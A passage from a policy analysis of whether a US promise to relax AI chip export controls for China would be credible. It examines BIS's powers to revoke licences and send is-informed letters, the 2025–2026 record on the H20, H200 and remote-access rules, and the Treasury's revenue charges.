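Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the monitoring system raises an alarm in 80 percent of years when China cheats and 10 percent of years when it does not, and that Washington revokes relief at every alarm. If Washington initially sees a one in five chance that China is cheating, it should expect a third of alarms to be false. For an honest China, false alarms alone account for 10 points of the 22 percent yearly risk it can tolerate. That leaves room for a risk of about 14 percent a year from changes of president, disputes over Taiwan and everything else.

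The alarms still have to deter cheating. China gains from a year of cheating only if the benefit exceeds d × (the added chance of revocation) × (V + L), because revocation would take away the rest of the deal (V) and impose the one-off loss (L). With the figures above, V is about 11.6 and the threshold is about 20, twice the value of a full year of relief. Suppose a higher standard of proof means that alarms follow 40 percent of cheating years and only 2 percent of honest ones. The system then catches half as much cheating, but the threshold falls only to about 17, because a safer deal is worth more to China and so gives it more to lose. Arbitrary revocation lowers the threshold much more. If Washington keeps the original alarms but also withdraws relief one year in ten for unrelated reasons, the threshold drops to about 12.5.

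Durable relief and conditional relief therefore conflict less than they seem to, because durability is mainly at odds with discretion. An American official who wants China to fear the penalty for cheating should want it imposed only for cheating. Still, no formula supplies the 80 and the 10. The two governments would have to agree on how often the monitoring errs, and each would have a motive to argue for the figure that suited it.

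China's promise has to pass the same test. Its officials could sincerely sign a compute limit and still be more tempted to break it later, once Huawei's growth means that China gives up more by complying. The model leaves this out because it holds C constant. If C rose to 12 while B stayed at 10, China would want to leave the deal even if the relief were perfectly safe. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by limiting its own future strength if that stops a rival from acting against it early. A compute limit is such a bargain, but its value to China would fall as American chips became easier to replace.

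Washington would also find it hard to recover from a Chinese breach. It could stop new shipments, but the chips already sold would keep working for years. Beijing cannot easily prove that it is complying. It can open every data centre it declares to inspectors, but it cannot show that no others exist, or that no Chinese company is renting computing power abroad under another name.

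## How a US export licence can be withdrawn

How likely Washington is to withdraw relief depends partly on how much work it takes, and withdrawing an export licence takes one letter. Section 750.8(a) of the EAR makes all licences "subject to revision, suspension, or revocation, in whole or in part, without notice". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also stop a licensed shipment at any stage. If the goods have already left, BIS can order their return or have them unloaded at any port of call.

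Until March 2011, that provision let BIS revoke a licence only when it knew that someone had broken the EAR or was about to. BIS then deleted this condition, explaining in the Federal Register's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2011) that it also wanted to be able to stop licensed sales in which the United States "may subsequently have an interest, including a foreign policy interest". BIS called the change a clarification and brought it into force at once, without asking for public comment. The old wording was closer to what Beijing would want from a deal, because it tied withdrawal to a breach. But the breaches it covered were of US export rules, which is different from a government exceeding a compute limit.

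A company applying for a licence has more procedural protection than one that already holds a licence. BIS has to decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days, though some inquiries pause the deadline. The Defense, State and Energy departments may object, and a disagreement can go up through three committees to the president. If BIS intends to refuse, it must give the applicant its legal basis in writing and allow 20 days for a reply. Part 750 sets out no such steps for a revocation.

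A licence also generally expires after four years, and a hardware licence has a maximum quantity and value, so Nvidia would need new ones to keep selling even if BIS never revoked any. A chip might instead qualify for a licence exception, a standing permission in the EAR that lets sellers ship without applying for a licence. But BIS can revise, suspend or revoke exceptions too, according to the eCFR's *Protective administrative measures*, the online text of a later part of the EAR.

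### Letters that impose a new licence requirement

Revocation works only on goods that already need a licence. For other goods, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send an is-informed letter, which tells a named company that it now needs a licence for a given product, customer or use. Section 744.21(b) of BIS's Export Administration Regulations (*Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*) allows this for "any item" if BIS finds an unacceptable risk of military use in China or a few other countries. Section 744.23(b) (*"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*) gives BIS a similar power over goods that might end up in a Chinese supercomputer or advanced chip factory. BIS can give notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days.

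One official, the deputy assistant secretary for export administration, can send such a letter or direct someone else to, but a committee drawn from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides whether to blacklist a Chinese company. According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis's briefing *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), BIS treats disobeying a letter like any other breach of a licence requirement.

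A letter from BIS binds only the companies that receive it, but few companies sell AI chips, so letters to Nvidia and its American rival AMD would stop most of the sales that a published rule would. BIS stopped sales of the H20 to China this way in April 2025. Even if Washington took the H200 off the control list, one official could restore the licence requirement for Nvidia the next day by citing a risk of military use.

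### What Congress and the courts can check

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, most US agencies have to publish a draft rule, invite comments and consider them before making it final. The act also lets people harmed by an agency's decision ask a court to overturn it as arbitrary. Section 1762 of ECRA, which appears as section 4821 in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts export control work from both provisions, with narrow exceptions. The president must give two congressional committees advance notice of any proposed amendment to the EAR and explain the reasons for it, but the section doesn't let the committees delay or block it. Revoking a licence or sending an is-informed letter doesn't change the text of the EAR, so the duty to notify doesn't seem to apply.

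The exemption from judicial review is older than ECRA. An older National Academies Press volume describes the Export Administration Act of 1979 as the only major export control statute of its time to exempt the Commerce Department from such review.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, a company that loses a licence can appeal within BIS if the decision affects it directly and adversely. In court, it can argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers under the statute, though the second argument is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to order a Chinese textile company's removal from a Commerce Department blacklist while its case continued, because the company was unlikely to show that Commerce had clearly overstepped ECRA. A company that BIS penalises is in a stronger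 position to challenge it in court. When Commerce sanctioned Micei International under the older statute, the same court sent the company's challenge to a district court to be heard.

China's government has no comparable case to bring. BIS issues the licence to the exporter, so even the Chinese buyer doesn't hold it. A foreign government can sue in American courts over ordinary matters such as a broken contract. To sue over chips, it would need a right to them under US law, and a president's promise at a summit does not create one. Even a ratified treaty might not, because the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty becomes enforceable domestic law only if its own terms give it that effect or Congress passes a law to implement it. Beijing can retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets for cars and many other products.

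### How quickly each form of relief can end

The table lists forms of relief from easiest to hardest to undo. Most of these steps have no official deadline, so the delays are estimates based on recent cases and legal requirements.

| Form of relief | Who can end it | Steps | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten assurance to a company | The official who gave it, or a superior or successor | None | Same day |
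| Licence | BIS | A letter to the exporter | Same day |
| Review policy | BIS | A published rule, after notice to two committees of Congress; or BIS keeps the policy and refuses applications | Days to weeks by rule; no delay by refusal |
| Suspended rule | Nobody has to act once the suspension runs out; BIS can end it sooner | None on the expiry date; a short published rule before it | Until the expiry date, or days |
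| Repealed rule | BIS | Drafting, consultation with other departments, notice to the committees, publication | Weeks to months, but same day for companies that get a letter |
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds override | A bill through both houses | Months to years |

An unwritten assurance is the weakest kind of promise because the government can break it without formally withdrawing anything. If an official tells Nvidia that BIS will approve its applications, BIS can leave the next one unanswered, and Nvidia has no document to cite.

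An administration that had changed its mind could leave case-by-case review in place and refuse every application. A review policy still looks more durable because it is often part of the published rules. Section 744.23(d), for example, lists what BIS considers in an application, including "contract sanctity", or respect for contracts that companies have already signed.

Relief that comes from suspending a rule has the opposite weakness, because it ends unless officials act to extend it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had suspended a rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies until 9 November 2026. Four days before that date, it released the text of *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which extended the suspension only to 10 January 2027. It cited section 1762 as its authority for skipping public comment. A suspension does give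 both sides a date to plan around, whereas BIS can revoke a licence at any moment.

Repealing the rule protects against renewed controls less than its place in the table suggests. BIS would normally need time to draft a new rule and consult other departments, but in a crisis it could reissue the old text within days, or impose the controls by letter to Nvidia and AMD and issue a rule later.

BIS can reverse relief from a control unless a statute forbids that control. Letting the president's export control powers expire would not be enough. When the Export Administration Act lapsed in August 2001, successive presidents kept the EAR in force under emergency powers until Congress passed ECRA in 2018. Congress can also end licences by statute.

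A deal would probably combine several of these forms and be only as durable as the weakest one it relied on. H200 sales already depend on a review policy, individual licences and officials' willingness to keep granting them.

### The chip-design software letters of 2025

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out and test a chip before a factory makes it. The American companies Synopsys and Cadence and the German company Siemens together had more than 70 percent of the Chinese EDA market, according to a Reuters figure in Schnitger Corp's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025). The EAR already restricted this software for designing advanced chips that factories in China would make, but the three companies could sell it to most other Chinese customers without a licence.

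On 23 May 2025 BIS told Cadence and Siemens that they now needed a licence to export chip-design (EDA) software to China. According to Cadence's account to investors, quoted in TipRanks' *Cadence Design says engaging with BIS for clarification on EDA export license*, the requirement covered any export, re-export or transfer of EDA software and technology if a party to the sale was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere in the world. BIS gave the risk of military use as its reason. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May, after announcing its quarterly results, and suspended its financial forecasts for the next quarter and the full year that same day (Synopsys, 2025). Kirkland & Ellis called this a novel use of such letters, because earlier ones had usually named particular customers and these covered every company in China.

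The letters were part of a much larger set of restrictions. The Taipei Times (2025) carried a Reuters report that Washington had ordered many companies to stop shipping goods to China without a licence, including chemicals, machine tools and aviation equipment, and had revoked licences already granted to some suppliers. A source in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025) expected the letters to affect billions of dollars' worth of aerospace items. Soon afterwards, Reuters' *US suspends licenses to ship nuclear plant parts to China* reported that existing licences for nuclear equipment had been suspended, and a version of the story in Business Recorder added that GE Aerospace's licences to supply jet engines for China's COMAC airliners had been suspended too. The Reuters reporters Somasekhar and Freifeld wrote that the restrictions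 followed a US accusation that Beijing was slowing rare earth shipments.

In June the two governments reached an agreement under which China would ease its curbs on critical minerals and the United States would remove certain export controls. On 2 July BIS told all three software companies that it had withdrawn the requirements, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025). Siemens said the next day, in *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (2025), that it had restored full access and resumed sales and support in China. Synopsys and Cadence were still restoring access. The restrictions had lasted 40 days for Cadence and Siemens and 34 for Synopsys, less than half the time BIS may take to process a single licence application.

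BIS had justified the letters by the risk of military use. That risk is unlikely to have become acceptable in 40 days, but the supply of rare earths had changed. Kirkland & Ellis had suggested in June that BIS might retract the letters if the two governments reached a détente. So the legal test for sending a letter did little to restrain BIS, and a Chinese customer could not have kept its access by following American rules on military use. But Beijing learned that it could regain access within weeks when it had something Washington needed.

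BIS used the same power on ethane, a much less likely military product, which chemical companies turn into a raw material for plastics. Enterprise Products Partners, a Texas pipeline company, exports the gas. Its *Form 8-K* (2025) describes a BIS letter, also dated 23 May, that required a licence to sell ethane and butane to China because of the risk of military use. China had taken 40 percent of the ethane the company loaded at its Houston terminal in 2024. BIS later dropped the requirement for butane, but on 3 June it said it intended to refuse emergency permission for three ethane cargoes totalling 2.2 million barrels. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Informs Company of Intent to Deny Ethane Exports to China* (2025), Enterprise had 20 days to object, and the refusals would become final after 45. On 25 June, BIS wrote again to let the company load tankers and anchor them in foreign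 ports, but not unload them in China. It lifted the remaining licence requirement a week later, before the refusals became final.

The US kept restricting exports by letter after the trade truce of late 2025, in which it and China each suspended some of their measures. In April 2026, the Commerce Department wrote to several equipment makers telling them to stop certain shipments to two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, according to Air Freight News' *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*.

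### What a licence is worth

A licence is a poor promise about the distant future because it expires, covers a limited quantity and can be revoked overnight. But China keeps the chips that arrive before then. Suppose a licence covers a year's supply in twelve equal monthly batches, the buyers pay on delivery, and the risk of revocation is 22 percent over the year, spread evenly. China can then expect to receive about 88 percent of the chips. If the risk were 50 percent, it could expect about 70 percent. Over four years of equal deliveries, it could expect about 63 percent if the yearly risk were 22 percent and about 33 percent if it were 50 percent. These estimates leave out the harm from planning around chips that never arrive, but they suggest that a licence is valuable to a buyer who wants chips this year.

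For the same reason, a licence suits an exchange made in small steps much better than a deal in which Beijing opens all its data centres at the start in return for four years of shipments.

Revocation also costs American companies sales, but the evidence that this makes officials hesitate is weak. The risk to Synopsys's forecasts and Enterprise's exports did not stop BIS from sending the letters in 2025. The Biden administration had accepted similar costs the year before, when it revoked Intel's and Qualcomm's licences to sell chips to Huawei (GZERO Media, *US revokes permission to sell chips to Huawei*). Company losses may have helped shorten the 2025 restrictions, but the minerals agreement is enough to explain their end.

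BIS has no practical way to recover chips from a Chinese data centre, though it still claims authority over their resale or transfer inside China. Its power over goods in transit matters less for chips than it did for ethane, because chips usually travel by air and are in transit for hours, while a tanker is at sea for weeks. Chips that a customer has ordered but not received are much more vulnerable to a licence withdrawal.

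The US can also cut off support for products already sold. Kirkland & Ellis noted that during the software dispute, Chinese customers could keep using the copies they had installed, but American suppliers could not send them updates, patches or other services. For AI chips, the equivalent restrictions would cover replacement parts, software updates and help from Nvidia's engineers. Section 744.23 already requires a licence for chips and computers that a seller knows are for maintaining or repairing a supercomputer in China. Blocking software would be harder, because Nvidia offers much of it as a free download.

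## How US chip policy changed between January 2025 and December 2026

BIS changed its AI chip policy through letters, review policies and published rules, and some changes were at first only announcements. The table lists the main changes. The H200 decision has two rows because Trump announced it five weeks before BIS wrote the rule.

| Date | Change | Instrument | Notice | Stated reason | Effect |
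|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Interim final rule | Four months for most provisions | Keep advanced AI from malicious actors and open it to trusted buyers | Tighter |
| 9 April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Letter to Nvidia | None | Risk of use in a Chinese supercomputer | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS disowns the diffusion rule | Announcement | None | Burden on US firms, harm to relations with other countries | Looser |
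| 14 July 2025 | H20 sales to resume | Assurance to Nvidia | None | Keep Chinese developers on American technology; rare earths | Looser |
| 8 December 2025 | H200 sales to China | Announcement by Trump | Five weeks before the rule | American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers | Looser |
| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and its equivalents | Final rule | None | US leadership in AI | Looser |
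| 31 May 2026 | BIS says controls cover Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries | Guidance | None | Clarifying a requirement from 2023 | Tighter in practice |
| 19 November 2026 | Limits on rented computing; diffusion rule rescinded | Interim final rule | Three days; 90 for existing data centres | Stop evasion through third countries | Tighter |

### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule five days before it left office. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into tiers. It would also have controlled some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

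In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that this left companies unsure whether the parts of the rule that restated older BIS guidance still applied. The replacement took eighteen months. As late as July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that he didn't think the rule was "worth replacing", though he promised further action on chips, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

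In November 2026 BIS removed most of the rule from the EAR. BIS says this formalised a rescission it had announced in May 2025. McGuire was therefore right that the rule was still part of the regulations. Nobody tried to enforce it, but for eighteen months Chinese firms renting computers abroad had only BIS's announcement to rely on.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 BIS sent Nvidia an is-informed letter requiring a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that officials had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer and had said on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. The company took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for H20 inventory it could no longer sell and supplies it had committed to buy.

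In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence indefinitely to sell its H20 chip in China, but it changed its position within three months. On 14 July Nvidia announced that it would apply for licences again because the government had assured it that they would be granted. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump four days earlier. The administration later asked for 15 percent of the revenue from these sales, and Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips.

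Officials gave conflicting reasons for lifting the ban. In July they claimed, for the first time, that it had been a bargaining chip all along. *Back to the Future*, a note published that month by the research firm Rhodium Group, points out that BIS had sent the letter on the day Washington raised tariffs on China to 125 percent, and shortly after China had put export controls on seven rare earths. Commerce Secretary Lutnick suggested that lifting the ban was a concession in return for rare earth magnets, but Treasury Secretary Bessent had told the Senate a few weeks earlier that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". Lutnick also gave the commercial reason of getting Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack".

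Rhodium sorts US controls into foundational ones, meant to hold back China's chip industry for good, and transactional ones, which Washington imposes in order to trade them away. The chip-design software letters of May 2025 were transactional by this account. Rhodium could not decide which kind the H20 ban was, and Beijing would have had the same difficulty. If Washington imposed the ban because of the supercomputer risk, China had little to gain by bargaining over it, but if Washington meant to trade it away, the risk was a pretext.

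The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports former US officials' criticism that trading national security decisions for commercial concessions could contradict the past US practice of refusing China's attempts to negotiate on such terms. This inconsistency makes a US promise harder to believe, but it also makes it conceivable that the US would offer chips in exchange for a compute limit, which a government that never negotiates over export controls could not do.

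### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD its MI325X, to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the US government. He wrote on social media that he had informed Xi. This was the closest the US came in these two years to making China a promise about AI chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security carried it out 38 days later. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) makes the relief depend on two measures of a chip. One is total processing performance (TPP), roughly the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The TPP limit is 21,000. The H200 is under it at about 15,800 (1,979 × 8), and the B200 is over it at about 36,000. The other measure is memory bandwidth, which must be under 6,500 gigabytes a second.

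A chip below both limits gets case-by-case review only if it was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule and the exporter certifies that the sale meets several conditions. Exports must not delay any American order or take factory capacity from more advanced chips for American users. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. A laboratory headquartered in the United States, with no financial interest in the sale, must test samples from every shipment, and the testing must take place in the United States. Military uses remain prohibited. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers so that no barred company can use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places.

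The 50 percent cap would probably become more restrictive as a chip ages. BIS applies it to each product separately, comparing aggregate shipments to China with those to American customers. If that means running totals, China's allowance for the H200 stops growing when American customers stop buying it, and they have already had two newer generations to choose from.

The relief covers only exports from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. BIS kept its presumption of denial for shipments from other countries and for Chinese companies' operations abroad. BIS called the new policy "discretionary". The policy guaranteed no quantity and took effect the day it was published, with no public comment.

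None of the conditions depends on what the Chinese government does. BIS justified the rule by the benefits of American leadership in AI. Trump, quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, spoke of jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. An official who decided that the sales no longer helped American firms could withdraw the relief without contradicting the reasons given for it, whatever China had done in the meantime.

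### Approved chips and delivered chips

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under ECRA to publish licensing records that are normally confidential. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports that companies requested 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS approved more than 879,000. The Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) gives the exact number approved as 879,868 chips across 21 applications as of 11 May. BIS had therefore approved about 26 percent of the chips requested.

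BIS had still approved a large number of chips, equal to roughly a full year of production at Huawei, China's leading supplier, and perhaps to several years. Rhodium reported estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 that ranged from 200,000 to 700,000 or more.

BIS approved all the chips that Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD requested (150,000, 43,000 and 4,000, respectively). It approved 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 that Alibaba requested, Business Today reported. The four companies account for 31 percent of the approved chips, and the Pentagon now lists all of them as linked to the Chinese military. Tencent has been on the list since January 2025. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February 2026, removed them, and put them back in June, after BIS had approved their purchases.

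None of the chips had shipped by May. At a hearing on 14 July, Kessler called the quantity delivered "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Part of the delay was due to China, which first allowed the purchases only around mid-July. Sales then picked up, and Nvidia booked $2.4 billion from H200s in China in the three months to October, about 2.2 percent of its data-centre revenue. At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, that would be 96,000 chips, or about a ninth of the number approved by May.

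In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had halted all H200 shipments to China, including those Washington had approved. Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) quotes a company statement saying that Nvidia had stopped shipments "despite receiving some licences". The government's position had hardly changed, and on 20 November Bessent said that sales of older chips needed no further restrictions.

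Chinese buyers had a favourable rule for ten months but received worthwhile deliveries under it for perhaps four. The revocation risk defined earlier counts only withdrawals by Washington, not licensing delays, refusals of most of what a buyer wants, or a seller's decision that the business is no longer worth the trouble. A compute deal that promised China permission to buy would leave all of these risks with China, whereas one that promised a number of delivered chips would have to address them.

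### Megaspeed and the rule on rented computing

Nvidia's halt came during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company and a large Nvidia customer. Chinese firms remotely use the computing power in Megaspeed's data centres, and US authorities are investigating whether the company also diverted restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scandal developed. On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Huang acknowledged an affair with her on 8 November and resigned four days later. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, after Trump lobbied the directors.

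The Commerce Department also drew criticism. The Times reported that Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Bessent complained publicly that Commerce had been slow to restrict the company. On 23 November, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms to its Entity List, which bars most US exports to the companies on it.

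The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the new rule on rented computing on 15 November, between Huang's resignation and his return. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) includes an unusual credit, saying the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that departments disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing and authorship more than the idea, because Kessler had promised new chip rules in July and 132 pages of regulation could not have been drafted in two weeks.

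The rule requires anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, to get a licence if they know that it provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or a few other places. That is about 750 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800). BIS counts data centres that share resources as a single system, so operators cannot get under the threshold by splitting the work between sites. A supplier who cannot find out who a data centre's customers are must assume that it exceeds the threshold. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS exempted systems that only recommend products or content, which the big Chinese shopping and video companies use heavily.

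BIS also imposed licence requirements on chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report their shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved parties. The administration had loosened controls on the Emirates only that July, so policy has been unsteady towards friendly countries as well.

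The preamble, where BIS reinterpreted its older text, should worry Beijing most. Since 2023 the EAR had required a licence for chips destined "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Most companies took this to mean chips that a Chinese firm received. BIS now says that the control "has never been limited" to those, and also covered data centres abroad where a Chinese firm was the buyer or used more than half of the computing power. It advised suppliers who had read the text differently to report themselves. Yet BIS had previously told companies that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give itself authority over such services. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the new reading contestable, and a court might agree if a case ever reached one.

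If BIS can say in 2026 that its rules already prohibited something in 2023, it could also narrow a promise of relief without withdrawing it. For example, if a deal allowed China to buy chips "for civilian use", BIS could later say that this had never included a cloud company with one military customer.

### The case that a US promise is worthless

A sceptic in Beijing could put the record together like this:

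1. Washington changed or reinterpreted its AI chip controls seven times in 22 months, usually without notice.
2. It did so because of trade fights, lobbying and a scandal, and not because Chinese buyers had broken any condition.
3. A promise of relief would rest on the same powers, in the hands of the same kind of officials.
4. A promise that officials can drop for reasons unrelated to China's conduct is worth nothing, so China should give up nothing for it.

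The count of seven is right if the H200 decision counts once, but three of the seven loosened controls. BIS disowned the diffusion rule, let Nvidia sell the H20 again and made H200 sales possible. A Chinese buyer could lawfully order a much better American chip in November 2026 than in January 2025, although it had lost much of its access to rented ones. Washington also held back from some restrictions it could have imposed. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that Commerce had added no Chinese companies to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest such gap in more than a decade.

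The claim about motives is better supported. Chinese data centres did nothing in April 2025 to make the H20 more dangerous than it had been in March. The Chinese government, however, had restricted rare earths, and the July reversal followed an agreement on them. US policy responded to pressure from Beijing rather than to compliance. This is somewhat reassuring, because it gives China a way to enforce a deal, but it also suggests that cutting off magnets works better than keeping promises. The Megaspeed case fits the claim less well, because the suspected diversion of chips, if it happened, was the kind of conduct that export controls are meant to punish.

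A deal would rest on the same powers, but officials would have more to lose by using them. Until now, BIS could change course without losing any Chinese commitment on computing power, because there was none. Under a compute limit, officials who withdrew relief would lose the inspections and the ceiling on China's computing power. It is hard to say whether that would deter them during a scandal. In April 2025, a $4.5 billion loss for Nvidia, America's most valuable chip company, did not stop the government from changing course.

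The argument fails at its last step. In the earlier model, which uses invented figures, China could still gain from a deal with a revocation risk of up to 22 percent a year.

### Inconsistent policy and broken promises

The sceptic also treats inconsistent policy as a broken promise. Most of the changes in the table broke no promise to China because Washington had not made one. It never promised Beijing, for example, that it would enforce the diffusion rule or drop it. Nvidia had built the H20 to published limits and Chinese firms had planned around it, so they could reasonably expect sales to continue, and BIS upset that expectation when it stopped them. But a published limit only tells companies what the law is today. The November rule is as clear a reversal as any in the table, but the guidance on cloud services that it contradicts was also a statement to companies. Beijing has accused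 Washington of breaching their trade arrangements, but that is a separate dispute about what those arrangements required.

When Washington did make a promise, it had a better record of keeping it than its reputation suggests. It told Nvidia in July 2025 that it would license the H20, and it did. Trump told Xi that December that approved customers could buy the H200, and BIS wrote the rule, approved hundreds of thousands of chips and left the policy in place through the worst month of the scandal. Chinese buyers can fairly complain that BIS took months to approve a quarter of what they wanted, but nobody had promised them a quantity. Both promises were easy to keep, however, because they suited Nvidia, brought the Treasury money and did not have to survive a change of president.

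Washington more or less kept its two small promises to China, but there is a good deal of evidence that it can suddenly withdraw permissions it never promised. A crude estimate of that risk uses three things that Chinese firms could lawfully do at some point in this period: buy the H20, buy the H200 and rent advanced chips abroad. The time for which each was open between 15 January 2025 and 4 December 2026 adds up to about 4.35 years, excluding the three months of the H20 ban. Washington withdrew or sharply cut two of them, the H20 in April 2025 and rented computing in November 2026. That is 0.46 withdrawals per year of access, or about a 37 percent chance of losing a given one within a year.

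This estimate is well above 22 percent, but it rests on only two events. The usual statistical range for a count of two is an annual risk of about 8 to 76 percent, so the record is consistent with both a deal China should take and one it should refuse. The estimate is also likely to be too high for a negotiated deal, because such a deal would give Washington something to lose and because the H20's withdrawal lasted only three months. But it leaves out Nvidia's decision to stop shipping H200s. A Chinese cloud company waiting for chips has little reason to care whether BIS or Nvidia cancelled the delivery, and counting Nvidia's decision as a third withdrawal raises the estimate to about 50 percent.

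## Whether payments to the US Treasury make permission last

Since August 2025 Washington has tried to charge American companies for permission to sell AI chips to China. If the Treasury earns money from the sales, officials have a reason to let them continue, and Beijing would want them to have such a reason before it relies on looser controls. But Washington might also raise the price or decide it no longer wants the money.

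### The 15 percent share

The administration asked for a share of H20 revenue only after it had assured Nvidia that it would license the chip again. Trump said he had told Huang he wanted Nvidia to "pay us as a country something". On 11 August 2025 he confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their Chinese revenue from the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in exchange for licences. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) reports that Bessent called the deal a "beta test" and asked why the government shouldn't extend it.

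The government never wrote the deal into a regulation. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licences did not list the payment as a condition, and the White House said that the legality and mechanics were "still being ironed out", Tom's Hardware reported. Two weeks later, Nvidia told investors that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15 percent but had published no rule, according to Fortune (2025). TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales* quotes Nvidia as saying that it didn't have to pay until it saw "a true regulatory document". Licences are harder to rely on when the payment terms are unwritten, because officials could refuse the next one over a debt that was never defined.

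### How the 25 percent charge became a tariff

Trump raised the rate to 25 percent when he announced the H200 decision that December. A White House official said the government would collect it as an import tax on chips arriving from Taiwan, according to Dawn's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*. On 14 January 2026 Trump imposed the tax by proclamation under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. That section lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods if the commerce secretary finds that the way they are entering the country threatens national security.

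The charge results from two measures. The BIS rule on the H200 requires chips to be tested in the United States before they go to China, so a chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese buyer must enter America first. Under the proclamation, Nvidia then owes a tariff of 25 percent of the chip's value. Chips for American data centres, repairs, research, startups and consumer products are exempt, and the commerce secretary can add further exemptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) found it unclear whether any chip that stays in the country would ever incur the tariff.

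The tariff now has a firmer legal basis than the permission to export. Customs must collect the tariff until a president changes the proclamation, while BIS can still refuse or revoke the licences. Nvidia also pays the tariff when the chips enter the United States, and BIS can then stop them from leaving for China.

### What the Treasury collected

When Trump announced the 15 percent share, McKay estimated in *NVIDIA and AMD to Give U.S. 15% of China AI‑Chip Revenue* that it could bring in more than $1 billion a quarter if sales recovered, but they did not. By late August 2025 Nvidia had shipped nothing under its new H20 licences, according to a company filing quoted by Capital Brief. In the following quarter it sold about $50 million of H20s, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call.

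The Treasury does not seem to have published receipts for either charge, but Nvidia's sales put an upper limit on what it could have paid. The table leaves out AMD.

| Nvidia's quarter ending | Sales | Rate | Most the charge could have raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About $50 million | 15% | $7.5 million |
| July 2026 | Under $890 million | 25% | Under $223 million |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 25% | $600 million |

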